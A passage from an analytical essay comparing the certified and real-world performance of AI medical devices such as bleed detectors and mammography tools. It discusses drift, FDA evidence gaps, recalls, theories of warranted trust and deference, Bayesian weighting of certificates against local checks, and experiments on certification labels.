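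A hospital that read only the Danish result might therefore rely too little on the newer version. Updates can also make a product worse on some scans, and hospitals cannot detect that from an old performance record. Antulov and colleagues wanted to run both versions on the same scans, but the product does not allow hospitals to use two versions at once. Without such a comparison, nobody can tell how much of the difference between the studies comes from the software and how much from the patients.

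Performance can also drift while the software stays the same. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes population shifts, where the patients change, from acquisition shifts, where a hospital changes or updates the instruments that produce the images. An ageing population mostly changes the mix of cases, and the transfer bound limits how far performance can fall as long as the software's error rate on each kind of case stays the same. A new scanner can change those error rates, in which case the hospital has to measure them again.

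Users can also cause drift. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) argue that people change their behaviour in response to a system's output and find new uses for the system, but they do not measure how often this happens. If quick alerts encouraged emergency doctors to order scans for milder symptoms, for instance, the share of scans with a bleed would fall and a larger share of alerts would be false. deVadoss's scheme does not solve this problem, because a declared mix of cases goes out of date when the system alters which cases it receives.

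Staff can easily overlook a moderate decline. The Danish hospital had 63 scans with a bleed in three months. If the software's sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, it would miss the bleed in about 13 scans a quarter instead of about 6. Nobody would be alerted to the additional misses, so someone would have to compare the software's output with the final reports and keep count to notice them.

### How people use the output

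A bleed detector usually flags a scan for a radiologist, who makes the diagnosis and decides what to do. The benefit to patients therefore depends on how well the software and the radiologist perform together, which a test of the software alone does not measure.

In Stockholm, the first radiologist to read each scan caught 86.4% of bleeds without AI. Järlevi and colleagues calculated that these radiologists would have caught 96.0%, with no additional false positives, if they had used Aidoc's software, accepted every correct alert and dismissed every false one. The researchers call this an upper limit because real radiologists get tired of alerts and sometimes defer to wrong ones.

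Real radiologists gained much less in *Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage* (2024), which compared readings with and without an AI tool. According to Willemink, it covered 9,954 scans at one centre in Alabama. Radiologists caught 98.9% of bleeds with the tool and 98.6% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Their specificity was slightly lower with the tool (99.3%) than without it (99.8%). Scans with a bleed took an average of 149.9 minutes to report with the tool and 147.1 minutes without it.

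These radiologists were already catching nearly every bleed, so the tool could help them find few more. Triage software is mainly meant to save time, but this tool did not measurably do so. A hospital could confirm the tool's certified accuracy on its own scans and still find that it saves no time.

Delays can also occur after the reading. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* (2025) describes a study by Bark and colleagues in which timely detection did not lead to faster escalation of treatment. It also cites an evaluation by Del Gaizo and colleagues in which the software failed to process 5.5% of the scans that contained a bleed. A developer can leave such scans out of a test, but a hospital still has to care for those patients. If software catches 90% of the bleeds it processes and fails to process 5.5% of them, it catches about 85% of all bleeds.

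Some problems arise because people use a product differently from how its manufacturer expected. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) classified safety reports on 903 AI devices from the United States and Europe. Of the 43 devices that manufacturers had recalled, 12 had reports of usage problems, 11 of software problems and 10 of wrong or unexpected output. The counts are too close to rank the three categories, and one device can appear in several, but they show that faulty output is only part of what goes wrong after clearance.

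### Cleared products on ordinary hospital scans

Three of the comparisons above set a product's results on clinical scans against the figures for the same product at FDA clearance:

| Product and study | Scans with a bleed | Sensitivity / specificity at clearance | Sensitivity / specificity on clinical scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed detector, Chavoshi and colleagues | 3,136 of 48,208 | 93.6% / 92.3% | 81.5% / 97.4% |
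| RAPID ICH 1.0, Antulov and colleagues | 63 of 844 | 89.9% / 94.3% | 87.3% / 74.0% |
| RAPID ICH 3.0, Yedevalli and colleagues | 10.7% of the sample | 96.8% / 100% | 96.2% / 99.5% |

Compared with its clearance figures, the first detector missed more bleeds but raised fewer false alarms. Chavoshi and colleagues call its performance worse than at clearance, but only its sensitivity was worse. With any detector, requiring scans to look more suspicious before an alert is raised can reduce false alarms but increase missed bleeds. A stricter alert setting may therefore explain part of the difference, along with the mix of bleeds.

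Errors in the reference standard may explain another part of the gap. The researchers used the language model GPT-4o to extract the diagnoses from radiologists' written reports, and in their check it had a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 97%. If 5% of the scans it labelled as bleeds had no bleed, and the software correctly flagged none of them, the software's true sensitivity would be about 86% rather than 81.5%, which is still well below the clearance figure.

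The small drop in sensitivity in the Danish study is not evidence of a real decline, because the sample had only 63 bleeds and the 95% confidence interval (76.5% to 94.4%) includes the clearance figure. The 20-point drop in specificity is far too large to be chance, but the hospital used one scanner and one protocol, so another site could have fewer false alarms. A first-year radiology resident who read the same scans did better on both measures, with 95.2% sensitivity and 90.8% specificity.

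Version 3.0 came within a point of its clearance figures, so a gap is not inevitable. In a Stockholm study of three products, all with FDA clearance and a European CE mark, Aidoc's also did well, with a sensitivity of 90.3%, close to the pooled figure of 89.9% for commercial tools, and a specificity of 99.0%. The other two caught only 61.4% and 63.6% of the bleeds, with specificities of 97.2% and 97.5%.

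Järlevi and colleagues do not give clearance figures for the three products, so their study does not show how much each product's performance in use differed from its certified figure. But a hospital choosing among these cleared products could have ended up with one that missed more than a third of its bleeds. The makers of the two weaker products asked to remain anonymous, so other hospitals cannot tell whether they own one of them. Aidoc's product, the best of the three, did less well at the Geneva hospital, where its sensitivity was 84%, perhaps because the scans there were harder. The Stockholm researchers had excluded patients with tumours and those with a recent earlier scan.

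The evidence from breast imaging is harder to interpret. At the 2025 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Sarah Eskreis-Winkler presented a check of Transpara at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York. According to AuntMinnie's *AI's performance in clinical settings may differ from literature* (2025), her team assembled four groups of 200 screening mammograms before the centre began using the product. Many of the women had a history of breast cancer or a high lifetime risk. In the group whose cancers radiologists had found at screening, Transpara rated 73% of the mammograms as high risk and 19% as intermediate. The vendor's benchmark was for Transpara to rate more than 90% as "elevated" risk.

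The product fell well short of the benchmark, at 73%, if "elevated" means only the top category, but met it, at 92%, if the term also includes the intermediate category. The biopsy study of Transpara uses "elevated" for scores above 75 and "low" for scores below 43, which suggests that the term means only the top category. A hospital that misunderstood it could misjudge the product by almost 20 percentage points even if the benchmark contained no error.

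In another group, radiologists had read the mammograms as clear, but doctors diagnosed cancer within 18 months. Transpara rated 36% of these mammograms as high risk. As with the small bleeds in Stockholm, the software did worse on the cancers that people had missed, although finding about a third could still be valuable. The vendor also expected the software to rate more than 60% of cancer-free mammograms as low risk, but the news report gives no result for that benchmark. Because the team chose equal numbers for each group, the sample cannot show how often an alert would be correct in ordinary screening.

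These studies don't show the average gap across cleared products. Researchers may be more inclined to publish a surprising shortfall than a confirmation, while companies have the opposite incentive. In the systematic review of commercial bleed detectors, some tools, including RAPID ICH, performed worse in prospective studies than in retrospective ones. This could mean that performance drops in practice, but differences in patients and software versions could produce the same pattern.

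### Devices without a public test

For most cleared devices, nobody outside the company and the regulator can calculate the gap between certified and actual performance, because one or both figures are missing. Windecker and colleagues reviewed the public FDA records of 903 AI devices listed by the end of August 2024. They found a clinical performance study reported for 505 devices (55.9%), a statement that the company had done no such study for 218, and neither for the remaining 180.

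The records often gave little detail about the 505 reported studies. They listed 193 as retrospective, 41 as prospective without randomisation and 12 as randomised, but gave no design for the other 259. Results by sex were available for 145 devices and by age for 117, so for most of the devices, buyers could not check performance in these subgroups.

Only 183 devices on the list, about one in five, had a published sensitivity. Some devices, such as those that improve image quality, don't need one.

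A later, stricter count is much lower. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for registered trials of all 1,357 AI devices the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They linked 34 devices (2.5%) to a registered prospective trial, though they class four of these trials as retrospective in their own table. Twelve devices had results in the trial registry, and twelve had a peer-reviewed publication. Only three of the 1,059 radiology devices had a registered trial.

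Three of the 34 trials had a main outcome that patients would notice, such as survival, serious illness or the ability to function. Another 28 measured diagnostic accuracy or a similar substitute, and 3 measured aspects of the process, such as workflow. The other 1,354 devices may therefore still have evidence of accuracy. For example, a company can test a bleed detector thoroughly against expert readings without finding out whether patients live longer.

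The count of 34 is also probably too low. The researchers found trials through the registry links in the FDA's summaries, so they would have missed a trial that a hospital ran after clearance or that a company left out of its summary. A few missed trials would barely narrow the gap between 34 and 1,357.

Abulibdeh and colleagues stress that missing public evidence does not prove poor oversight, because the FDA also has monitoring mechanisms that outsiders cannot see. It also does not prove that the devices work badly, since an untested device may perform as well as its maker hopes. A hospital has no grounds for assuming that such a device shares the 12-point shortfall of another product, but it also has no reason to rely on any other particular figure.

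In AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, co-author Sebastián Cajas Ordóñez suggests that buyers ask for the trial's registration number and main outcome, and ask whether its patients resemble their own and whom it excluded. The last two questions are about the context mix. Pregnant women, for example, were ineligible for 42% of the cardiovascular trials. His figure for radiology is a third, but that is one of only three trials.

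### What recalls add

Recalls provide some evidence of what happens after clearance, even for devices without public studies. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 cleared AI devices to the FDA's recall database and linked 60 of them (6.3%) to 182 recalls. Manufacturers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors, the category closest to a performance gap. Another 44 concerned delayed or lost function, and 27 physical or biochemical hazards.

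Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, though about 97% of the devices had no recall in their first year. Lee and colleagues note that the 43.4% share is about double that for all devices cleared by the same route, and they suggest that the clearance process may overlook early failures. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because many AI devices were cleared too recently to have had a late recall.

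Devices without a reported clinical test were more likely to be recalled. Lee and colleagues estimate that the odds of recall were 2.8 times as high for these devices, after adjusting for manufacturer type, medical specialty and period of clearance. In the data that Ren and colleagues analysed, manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one.

That difference does not show that testing prevents recalls. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of products that combine software with hardware but only 2.1% of software-only products, and hardware can fail for reasons unrelated to AI. When Ren and colleagues adjusted for hardware and other characteristics, the link between clinical evidence and recalls became weak. For a typical device without earlier safety reports, they estimated a one-year recall risk of 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with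 one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost completely.

A clean recall record is weak evidence of accuracy. A missed bleed contributes to a recall only if somebody discovers it, connects it to the software and reports it. Manufacturers can also fix a fault through a software update, which Lee and colleagues counted only if the manufacturer had labelled it a recall.

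## Whether reliance should follow the certificate or the actual record

The system in the earlier example has a certified error rate of 3.8% but errs on 9.2% of one hospital's cases, because the hospital sees more hard cases than the test contained. Suppose the hospital's radiologists are right 93% of the time without it. Going by the certificate, they should defer to the system whenever it disagrees with them, since its certified accuracy is 96.2%. But its actual accuracy at the hospital is 90.8%, and by that figure they should not. Over 1,000 cases, deferring to the system would produce 92 errors, against 70 if they ignored it.

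### The case for each

The argument for actual performance is that whether a patient's bleed gets treated depends on how the software and the radiologist read that patient's scan. If the certified error rate changed from 3.8% to 1% and the software stayed the same, the software would miss the same bleeds. A certificate can affect patients only by changing what people do, and the change helps only if the certificate is a good guide to the errors the system will make on those patients' scans.

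A defender of the certificate can accept all of this and reply that nobody in the hospital can see actual performance. Staff may learn of a missed bleed weeks later or never. They have only a sample, usually a small one. Suppose the hospital checks 50 scans and compares the software's error rate with the radiologists' 7%. With a true error rate of 9.2%, the hospital will find three errors or fewer about 31% of the time and wrongly conclude that the software is more accurate than the radiologists. At another hospital, where the mix of cases matches the test, the true rate is 3.8%. That hospital will find four or more errors in 50 scans about 12% of the time and wrongly stop relying on the software. Even if the first hospital checked 200 scans, it would still reach the wrong conclusion about 11% of the time.

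Personal impressions are a worse guide to a system's performance than a deliberate count. A radiologist at the first hospital has about a 15% chance of seeing the software get its first 20 cases right. If a system fails badly once in 1,000 cases, someone who has used it 500 times has a 61% chance of never having seen such a failure. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns that AI systems "can quietly lower the threshold for doubt", and a run of good results could have this effect.

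A shared standard is also harder to bend. An outside assessor can fix the criteria before the test and apply them to every product. A department that checks its own purchase can decide afterwards that the scans with errors were unusual. Staff on different shifts, and the doctors who act on their reports, also benefit from a rule that everyone knows. (Following a certificate may give the hospital some legal protection too, but that affects who answers for an error, not how many errors occur.)

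Reliance should match actual performance, but the certificate and a count of errors in 50 scans are both only estimates of that performance. Wanting predictability is a good reason to have a written rule, but the rule doesn't have to use the certified figure. A hospital can base the rule on its own data and revise it on fixed dates.

The certificate matters most at the time of purchase, when there is no local record. *Trust in AI* (Shen, 2022) explains that a user with plenty of cases from the intended use can estimate the system's performance directly, while other users have to infer it from evidence such as tests on different data. As a hospital checks more scans, it can move from inference to direct estimation. Shen mentions heart patients who take their own pulse after receiving a pacemaker and gradually come to trust the device.

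### When a test result warrants trust

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2021) treats trust in an AI system as a belief that the system will keep to some contract, such as catching nearly all bleeds in emergency patients. The trust is warranted if the system's ability to keep the contract causes the trust. A doctor who trusts a program because of its polished interface has unwarranted trust, even if the program happens to be good, because the doctor would trust a worse program with the same interface just as much.

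Most users cannot follow a model's reasoning, so their trust comes from its results. Jacovi and colleagues describe this as trust in the evaluation scheme, and they set two independent requirements for it: the system must be able to keep the contract, and the scheme must be a sound way of finding out. A scheme is sound to the extent that:

- the test cases have correct labels and resemble the cases the user will bring
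- those cases change little over time
- a good score really means that the system can keep the contract

The 3.8% certificate doesn't warrant trust at a hospital where 40% of the cases are hard, because the test cases don't resemble the hospital's. It may warrant trust at a hospital with the same mix of cases as the test. A system can also perform well even if thescheme that certified it is unsound. If a company tests only on easy scans and its product turns out to handle hard ones equally well, buyers who trusted the result were lucky.

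To tell the two kinds of trust apart, Jacovi and colleagues propose measuring how much people trust a system, making the system worse, and measuring again. Warranted trust should fall. Suppose a supplier ships a worse version of its software a month after the audit. Staff who count the software's errors will eventually rely on it less, but staff who go by the seal on the product page will rely on it as before, because the certificate reflects only the software's quality on the day of the audit. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) makes the same point with a passport application. An AI agent checks a draft and records that it is ready, and then the applicant edits a required field. The check remains true of the old draft but does not justify submitting the new one.

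For rare and dangerous kinds of case, however, a good audit may be a better guide than years of local experience. Jacovi and colleagues regard cases from actual use as the most faithful guide to general performance, apart from drift over time, but note that nobody controls which cases turn up. A test designer can include as many examples of a rare bleed as they want.

### Reliable processes and reasons for belief

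Philosophers who study knowledge have a similar dispute. According to reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman developed in the 1970s, a belief is justified when it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, even if the believer does not know that the process is reliable. In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek extended this view to beliefs based on computer output and called it computational reliabilism. The rival view is that a belief is justified only if the believer has access to reasons for it.

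The two views judge the hospital's staff differently. One radiologist follows the software on every scan because of the certificate, which is a reason, but this process goes wrong in 9.2% of cases. Another has never seen a performance figure and follows the software only on routine scans, out of habit. That process is right 98% of the time, but the radiologist could not say why anyone should use it.

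Patients benefit from a reliable process whatever the radiologist knows, but a hospital has to find out which process is reliable before it can choose it. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue on these grounds that a theory meant to guide action must require reasons to believe that a process is reliable. Durán and Formanek had listed four sources of such reasons: verification and validation, tests of robustness, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. A certificate and a local record both belong on that list. Schmidt and Blatt add that most users cannot judge a complex system or identify trustworthy experts by themselves, so they need institutions that certify systems under public scrutiny.

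Schmidt and Blatt add the condition that the certifier must receive what they call a construction model, which describes the system's main parts and design choices, the problems its developers expect, and what they have done about them. If a client has kept this information confidential, as ISO/IEC 42006 can allow, then by this standard the certificate gives users a weak reason to believe the system's output.

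Schmidt and Blatt also argue that the required reliability rises with the stakes. Someone who vaguely remembers that the bank opens on Saturdays can reasonably skip Friday's queue if a late deposit would mean a small fine, but should check the opening hours if a late deposit would be disastrous. Where a missed bleed does far more harm than a false alarm, the hospital should therefore compare the software and the radiologists on each kind of error separately, instead of relying on a single accuracy figure.

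Schmidt and Blatt's other amendment concerns whose reliability matters. A robot's screen may label an object "door, 100%". A new user takes that as certain, while a developer who knows the software's limits does not, so the same output leads the developer to reliable beliefs and the new user to unreliable ones. Their main example is a robot that maps radiation for the police. The map covers only radiation from solid objects, so an officer who does not know this could misjudge a contaminated laboratory. They conclude that certification should extend to users' training and to how people interpret the output.

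### Deferring outright or weighing the evidence

A user with good reasons to think a system reliable still has to decide what to do with their own opinion. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) examines preemptionism, a view that the philosopher Linda Zagzebski and others have defended for human experts. On this view, the authority's verdict replaces the user's own reasons rather than being added to them.

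Its main support is the track-record argument. Suppose the certificate is correct for some hospital, so that the system is right 96.2% of the time and the radiologists 93%. If they follow the system in a random half of their disagreements with it, they will be right 94.6% of the time. As long as they can't tell its good answers from its bad ones, they will be more accurate the more often they follow it, and most accurate if they always do.

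Radiologists often do have some way of telling, so Lange prefers a total-evidence view, on which the output is one strong reason among others. A user defers by default, but withholds or reconsiders deference in four situations: the question lies outside the system's validated domain, there are signs of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has evidence that the system probably did not take into account. An example of the last is a radiologist who knows about a patient's recent brain surgery, which the software cannot access in the records.

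The example shows how much this can be worth. The system is right on 98% of routine cases and 80% of hard ones, and the hospital's mix is 60% routine and 40% hard. If the radiologists are equally good on both kinds, the options are:

| Rule | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate every case | 0.6 × 98% + 0.4 × 80% | 90.8% |
| Delegate none | 0.6 × 93% + 0.4 × 93% | 93.0% |
| Delegate only routine cases | 0.6 × 98% + 0.4 × 93% | 96.0% |

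The rule behind the last row is to follow whoever is right more often on the kind of case at hand. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) similarly recommends that lawyers using AI verify its output task by task, in proportion to the tool's strengths and weaknesses. A certificate with only an overall figure does not help with this.

The gain depends on which cases the radiologists get wrong. Suppose they were right on 98.5% of routine cases and 84.75% of hard ones, which also averages 93%. They would then be better than the system on both kinds and should never delegate. The gain also depends on their ability to recognise hard cases. If they mistook a quarter of the hard cases for routine ones and delegated those too, accuracy would fall from 96.0% to 94.7%. They would have to misjudge more than half of the hard cases before the rule did worse than ignoring the system.

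Lange's account is closer to preemptionism than it sounds. When none of the four conditions holds, the user defers, just as a preemptionist would. Unlike a preemptionist, the user has to keep looking for exceptions, which takes effort but, Lange argues, also keeps human experts from losing their skills. The condition about comparable authorities needs a limit, because the radiologists at this hospital are about as reliable as the system, so every disagreement would count as an exception. The user then has to decide whether to follow the radiologists or the system by looking at the figures for each kind of case.

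### Weighing a certificate against local checks

A hospital rarely knows the true error rates in the table. More often it has a certificate and a few local checks. Suppose the certificate reports 15 errors in 400 cases, an accuracy of about 96%, and the hospital finds 6 errors in 50 of its own cases, an accuracy of 88%. By the exact method for error counts, the local result is compatible with a true error rate from 4.5% to 24%, so the hospital cannot tell from its local checks alone whether the system is better than radiologists who err 7% of the time.

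Statisticians who design clinical trials face the same problem when they combine a small current study with a larger earlier one. A common solution, the power prior, is to count each earlier case as a fraction w of a current one:

estimated error rate = (15w + 6) / (400w + 50)

This is the simplest version. *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* gives the full one, in which the weighted counts define a beta distribution and so also show how uncertain the estimate is. Applied to the hospital, the formula gives:

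| Weight w | Certificate's cases count as | Estimated accuracy | Better than 93%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 95.3% | Yes, delegate |
| 0.5 | 200 | 94.6% | Yes, delegate |
| 0.19 | 77 | 93.0% | About equal |
| 0.1 | 40 | 91.7% | No |
| 0 | 0 | 88.0% | No |

The decision therefore depends on whether 400 certified cases count for more or less than about 77 local ones. Near that point, the evidence is weak either way. With a weight of 0.1, there is still roughly a one in three chance that the system is better than the radiologists, so the hospital should check more scans before making a final decision.

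According to *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials*, the main criticism of the method is that the weight is difficult to choose. One safeguard is to choose it early. *Using Bayesian Statistics in Confirmatory Clinical Trials in the Regulatory Setting* (2023) calls it crucial that companies and regulators agree on the prior information before a new trial enrols anyone. A hospital has the same reason to fix the weight before it looks at its own results. Otherwise, a manager who wants to justify the purchase can pick 0.5, and a radiologist who dislikes the software can pick 0.1.

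A sample's size alone is a poor reason to give it a high weight. *The Influence of Baseline Marijuana Use on Treatment of Cocaine Dependence* discounts earlier data because a large old sample can outweigh a small new one and because the two samples may differ. To prevent the first problem, *Bayesian Design and Analysis of Precision Trials with Partial Borrowing* (2026) recommends limiting the weights so that outside and local data count about equally. For the hospital, this means counting the certificate as 50 cases, a weight of 0.125. The estimated accuracy is then 92.1%, so the radiologists should not delegate. However, the cap is a convention, and a hospital whose cases closely match the test would discard good evidence by applying it.

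Similarity is the better guide. The method in *Bayesian Design and Analysis of Precision Trials with Partial Borrowing* sets the weights by comparing the characteristics of the cases, without using their outcomes. Other methods use outcomes too. *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) describes one, the commensurate prior, that automatically gives outside data less influence when they conflict with local data. They do conflict in the example, because if the certified rate of 15 in 400 were the true rate at the hospital, a check of 50 cases would find six or more errors only about 1% of the time.

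In some cases the certificate should get no weight. If the supplier has changed the software since the audit, the old count applies to a different product. A certificate also gives no evidence about kinds of cases the audit didn't cover, so the hospital can't tell from it whether the system is excellent or useless on them. deVadoss uses a result from his earlier work to show how much this matters. If a share ρ of the cases in use lies outside the audit, the worst-case loss from choosing the wrong policy is at least ρ/2, however precisely the audit measured the rest. With 20% of scans uncovered, that minimum is 10 failures per 100 scans.

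If the certificate breaks its errors down by kind of case, the hospital can estimate its own error rate before using the system. Suppose the 400 cases consisted of 360 routine ones with 7 errors and 40 hard ones with 8. The error rates are then 1.9% and 20%, and for the hospital's mix of 60% routine and 40% hard scans, the expected error rate is 0.6 × 1.9% + 0.4 × 20%, or about 9.2%. Besides the certificate, the hospital needs only the share of hard cases among its scans, which staff can count without knowing which outputs were wrong. The estimate is still uncertain because the rate for hard cases rests on 40 examples and the software may not work as well with this hospital's scanners, so local checks remain useful.

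### Wrong beliefs and wrong decisions

Better evidence about a system improves reliance only if people act on it sensibly. One radiologist, believing the certified error rate of 3.8%, accepts every answer the software gives. Another knows the true rate is 9.2% but still accepts every answer, perhaps from tiredness. Both are right 90.8% of the time, but a more accurate certificate would help only the first.

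Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that researchers confuse these problems when they label every accepted wrong answer as over-reliance. They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which a person goes with the AI. The appropriate level is what an ideally rational person would reach with the same information. A person over-relies if their level is higher than this and under-relies if it is lower, regardless of how any single case turns out.

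Guo and colleagues then split the total loss into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. To separate the two, they calculate what an ideal decision-maker would achieve if forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did. That decision-maker's loss is the reliance loss, and the rest of the real person's loss is discrimination loss.

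In the hospital example, if there are only two possible answers and the radiologists and the software err independently, they will disagree on about 15% of cases, and about 35% of those disagreements will be on routine cases. A radiologist who follows the software in exactly those disagreements gets the best result, 96.0% accuracy. One who also follows it in 35% of disagreements, but picks them at random, is right only 92.2% of the time. This radiologist has the appropriate reliance level but still does worse than one who ignores the software. All of this loss is discrimination loss, whereas for a radiologist who always accepts the software's answer, all of it is reliance loss.

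Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow it more than they should have, but that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following its advice on the wrong questions. In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better at this than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have done only slightly better than someone who always followed it, so the experiment could hardly have shown people and AI together outperforming the AI alone.

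These results come from online participants, and the ideal benchmark is hard to calculate when every case is different. Guo and colleagues used an upper estimate, which can credit the ideal decision-maker with more knowledge than anyone could have, and confirmed their conclusions with a more cautious estimate. If the law-test result holds more widely, telling users where the system fails will often achieve more than correcting a certificate's overall figure.

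### Decisions without a known right answer

All these calculations assume that each case has a right answer. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that researchers have applied calibrated trust far beyond the problems it suits. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail in fog, with a thunderstorm coming. An AI tool correctly recommends the left path as the shorter one. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The tool was accurate and the hiker's trust in it was well calibrated, but we can't judge from this whether the decision was good.

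Benk and Sokol distinguish small-world problems, where the options and possible outcomes are known, from large-world problems, where some of them are unknown or unknowable. Calibration requires a correct answer to compare the output with, a stable standard and a fixed set of goals. In a large-world problem all three may be missing, and an AI system's advice may even change what the user wants. They make the same criticism of Guo and colleagues' method, which they argue works only because somebody has already settled what the decision is about.

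This limits where calibration applies, as Benk and Sokol say, but does not refute it where it does apply. Whether a scan shows a bleed is close to a small-world question, but whether to operate on a frail 88-year-old with a small bleed is not, and no error rate for the software can settle it. Part of the hiker's trouble can also be explained more simply. The tool was accurate about length, but the hiker relied on it for safety, which was outside its contract in Jacovi and colleagues' sense of the word. Stating the contract would have made the mismatch clear.

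Benk and Sokol want AI systems to help people work out their goals and choose a strategy for deciding, but they report no experiment in which this led to better decisions. They also concede that most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice successful, however sound the reasoning behind it.

Their distinction between deciding a case and deciding in advance how to decide is useful even for bleeds. People often settle on a method beforehand, for example by adopting a rule or delegating, so that they don't have to think through every case. "Follow the software on routine scans" is such a rule. Certificates and local records are most useful when a department is choosing or revising its rule, and much less useful when someone is reading a single scan at two in the morning.

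### Judging the person and the system together

A patient receives the joint result of the radiologist and the software, and it doesn't matter to the patient which of them was right. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, take this as a reason to assess the two as a pair. On their version of computational reliabilism, a patient, manager or regulator may justifiably accept the pair's output if the pair, working in its usual way, is reliable for the task.

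Complementarity, where the pair makes fewer errors than either member would alone, is important evidence for this. The hospital that delegates only routine cases achieves it, with 96.0% for the pair against 93.0% and 90.8% for its members alone. However, Ferrario and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of more than 100 studies by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, in which people with AI often did better than people alone, but on average did not beat the better of the two, and did significantly worse than it on prediction tasks.

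A person and an AI can be reliable together even when the AI alone is not. Ferrario and colleagues imagine Jack, a mathematics student who uses a free chatbot that makes plausible mistakes. He asks it for alternative calculations, tests special cases and compares the results with his textbook. The chatbot has no certificate and is too unreliable at mathematics to justify one, but another student still has some reason to accept answers that Jack has worked out this way. A certificate for the AI alone would understate how far to rely on Jack's answers, and a good certificate could overstate how far to rely on answers from a hurried user who checks nothing.

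Complementarity has weaknesses as a standard. A person and an AI system that both perform poorly can achieve it by doing slightly better together. An average over all cases can also hide a group of patients for whom the pair does worse. Ferrario and colleagues therefore treat it as one indicator among several and advise regulators against requiring it.

It also ignores cost, so they propose subtracting it:

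net gain = reduction in errors − λ × cost of working together

Here λ is the smallest reduction in errors that an institution demands for each unit of cost. In the hospital, delegating only routine cases prevents 30 errors per 1,000 compared with the radiologists working alone. If sorting takes one minute per case, preventing each error takes about 33 minutes of staff time. That is worthwhile for a missed bleed, but perhaps not for an error that somebody would catch the next morning anyway. Ferrario and colleagues also describe an imaginary forensic laboratory where an examiner and a voice-recognition tool nearly always agree. The examiner has to document every extra step for court, so pursuing a small gain in accuracy can delay hearings and is not worthwhile for its own sake.

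The joint record of the radiologist and the software is harder to collect than the software's alone. A hospital has to store the radiologist's reading from before seeing the software's output, the output, the final report and, later, what the patient turned out to have. If it keeps only the last two, it can count the errors in the final reports but cannot tell whether the software caused any of them or prevented others.

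## How certification labels affect trust and reliance

A hospital could put a certification label on its bleed detector's startup screen. Radiologists who will never read the audit report would see the label before they had seen the software handle any scans. If the label makes them trust the software more, they may follow it more often, both when it is right and when it is wrong. Researchers have tested such labels on more than 2,500 people, with results ranging from a clear rise in trust to no effect. In most of these experiments, participants never used the system they were judging.

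### Trust before and after use

In April 2026, Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues presented an exception at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. In their online experiment, 644 people worked with an AI system that identified bacterial infestation. Each person's system was either certified or uncertified, and either reliable or unreliable. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a consultancy's summary of the experiment, reports average trust before use of 3.53 for certified systems and 3.19 for uncertified ones. Vigilance, or how closely people felt they needed to watch the system, was 3.67 with a certificate and 3.87 without.

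The summary does not give the scale's range. If it ran from 1 to 5, like a trust questionnaire Wischnewski published in 2025, which also covers vigilance, the two differences are 8.5% and 5% of that range. The certificate therefore made people somewhat more trusting and slightly less watchful when they knew nothing else about how well the system worked.

After participants had used the system, the certificate no longer directly affected their trust or vigilance, and the system's reliability was the strongest predictor of both. Participants apparently gave their own cases more weight once they had some, as the previous section recommends for a hospital.

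In the experiment, poor performance disappointed people more when the system was certified, and people who were more disappointed trusted the system less. For example, suppose people expect an uncertified system to be right 80% of the time and a certified one 90%. If both are right only 60% of the time, the first falls short by 20 points and the second by 30. The size of this loss of trust is unclear, because people with a certified system had more trust to lose and the summary does not compare the final trust of the two groups that had an unreliable system.

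Losing trust in a system that performs badly is reasonable. If the label led people to expect too much, the loss makes their expectations more accurate. It does harm only if they then trust the system less than its performance warrants, as when radiologists stop looking at alerts from a detector that still finds some of the bleeds they miss. A trust questionnaire cannot distinguish these two outcomes, because no point on its scale corresponds to a specific accuracy, such as 60%.

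People have misread labels before and been disappointed. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski et al., 2025) describes a 1999 study by Houston and Taylor of WebTrust, a seal for online shops. The seal covered a shop's business and security practices, but it raised shoppers' expectations of the products. Someone who takes an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as evidence that software is accurate makes the same mistake.

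### What the reliance result can show

In the experiment, certification also raised relative AI reliance when the system was unreliable, meaning that people whose first answer was wrong switched to the system's right answer more often. OwnYourAI concludes that certificates support appropriate reliance, especially on unreliable systems.

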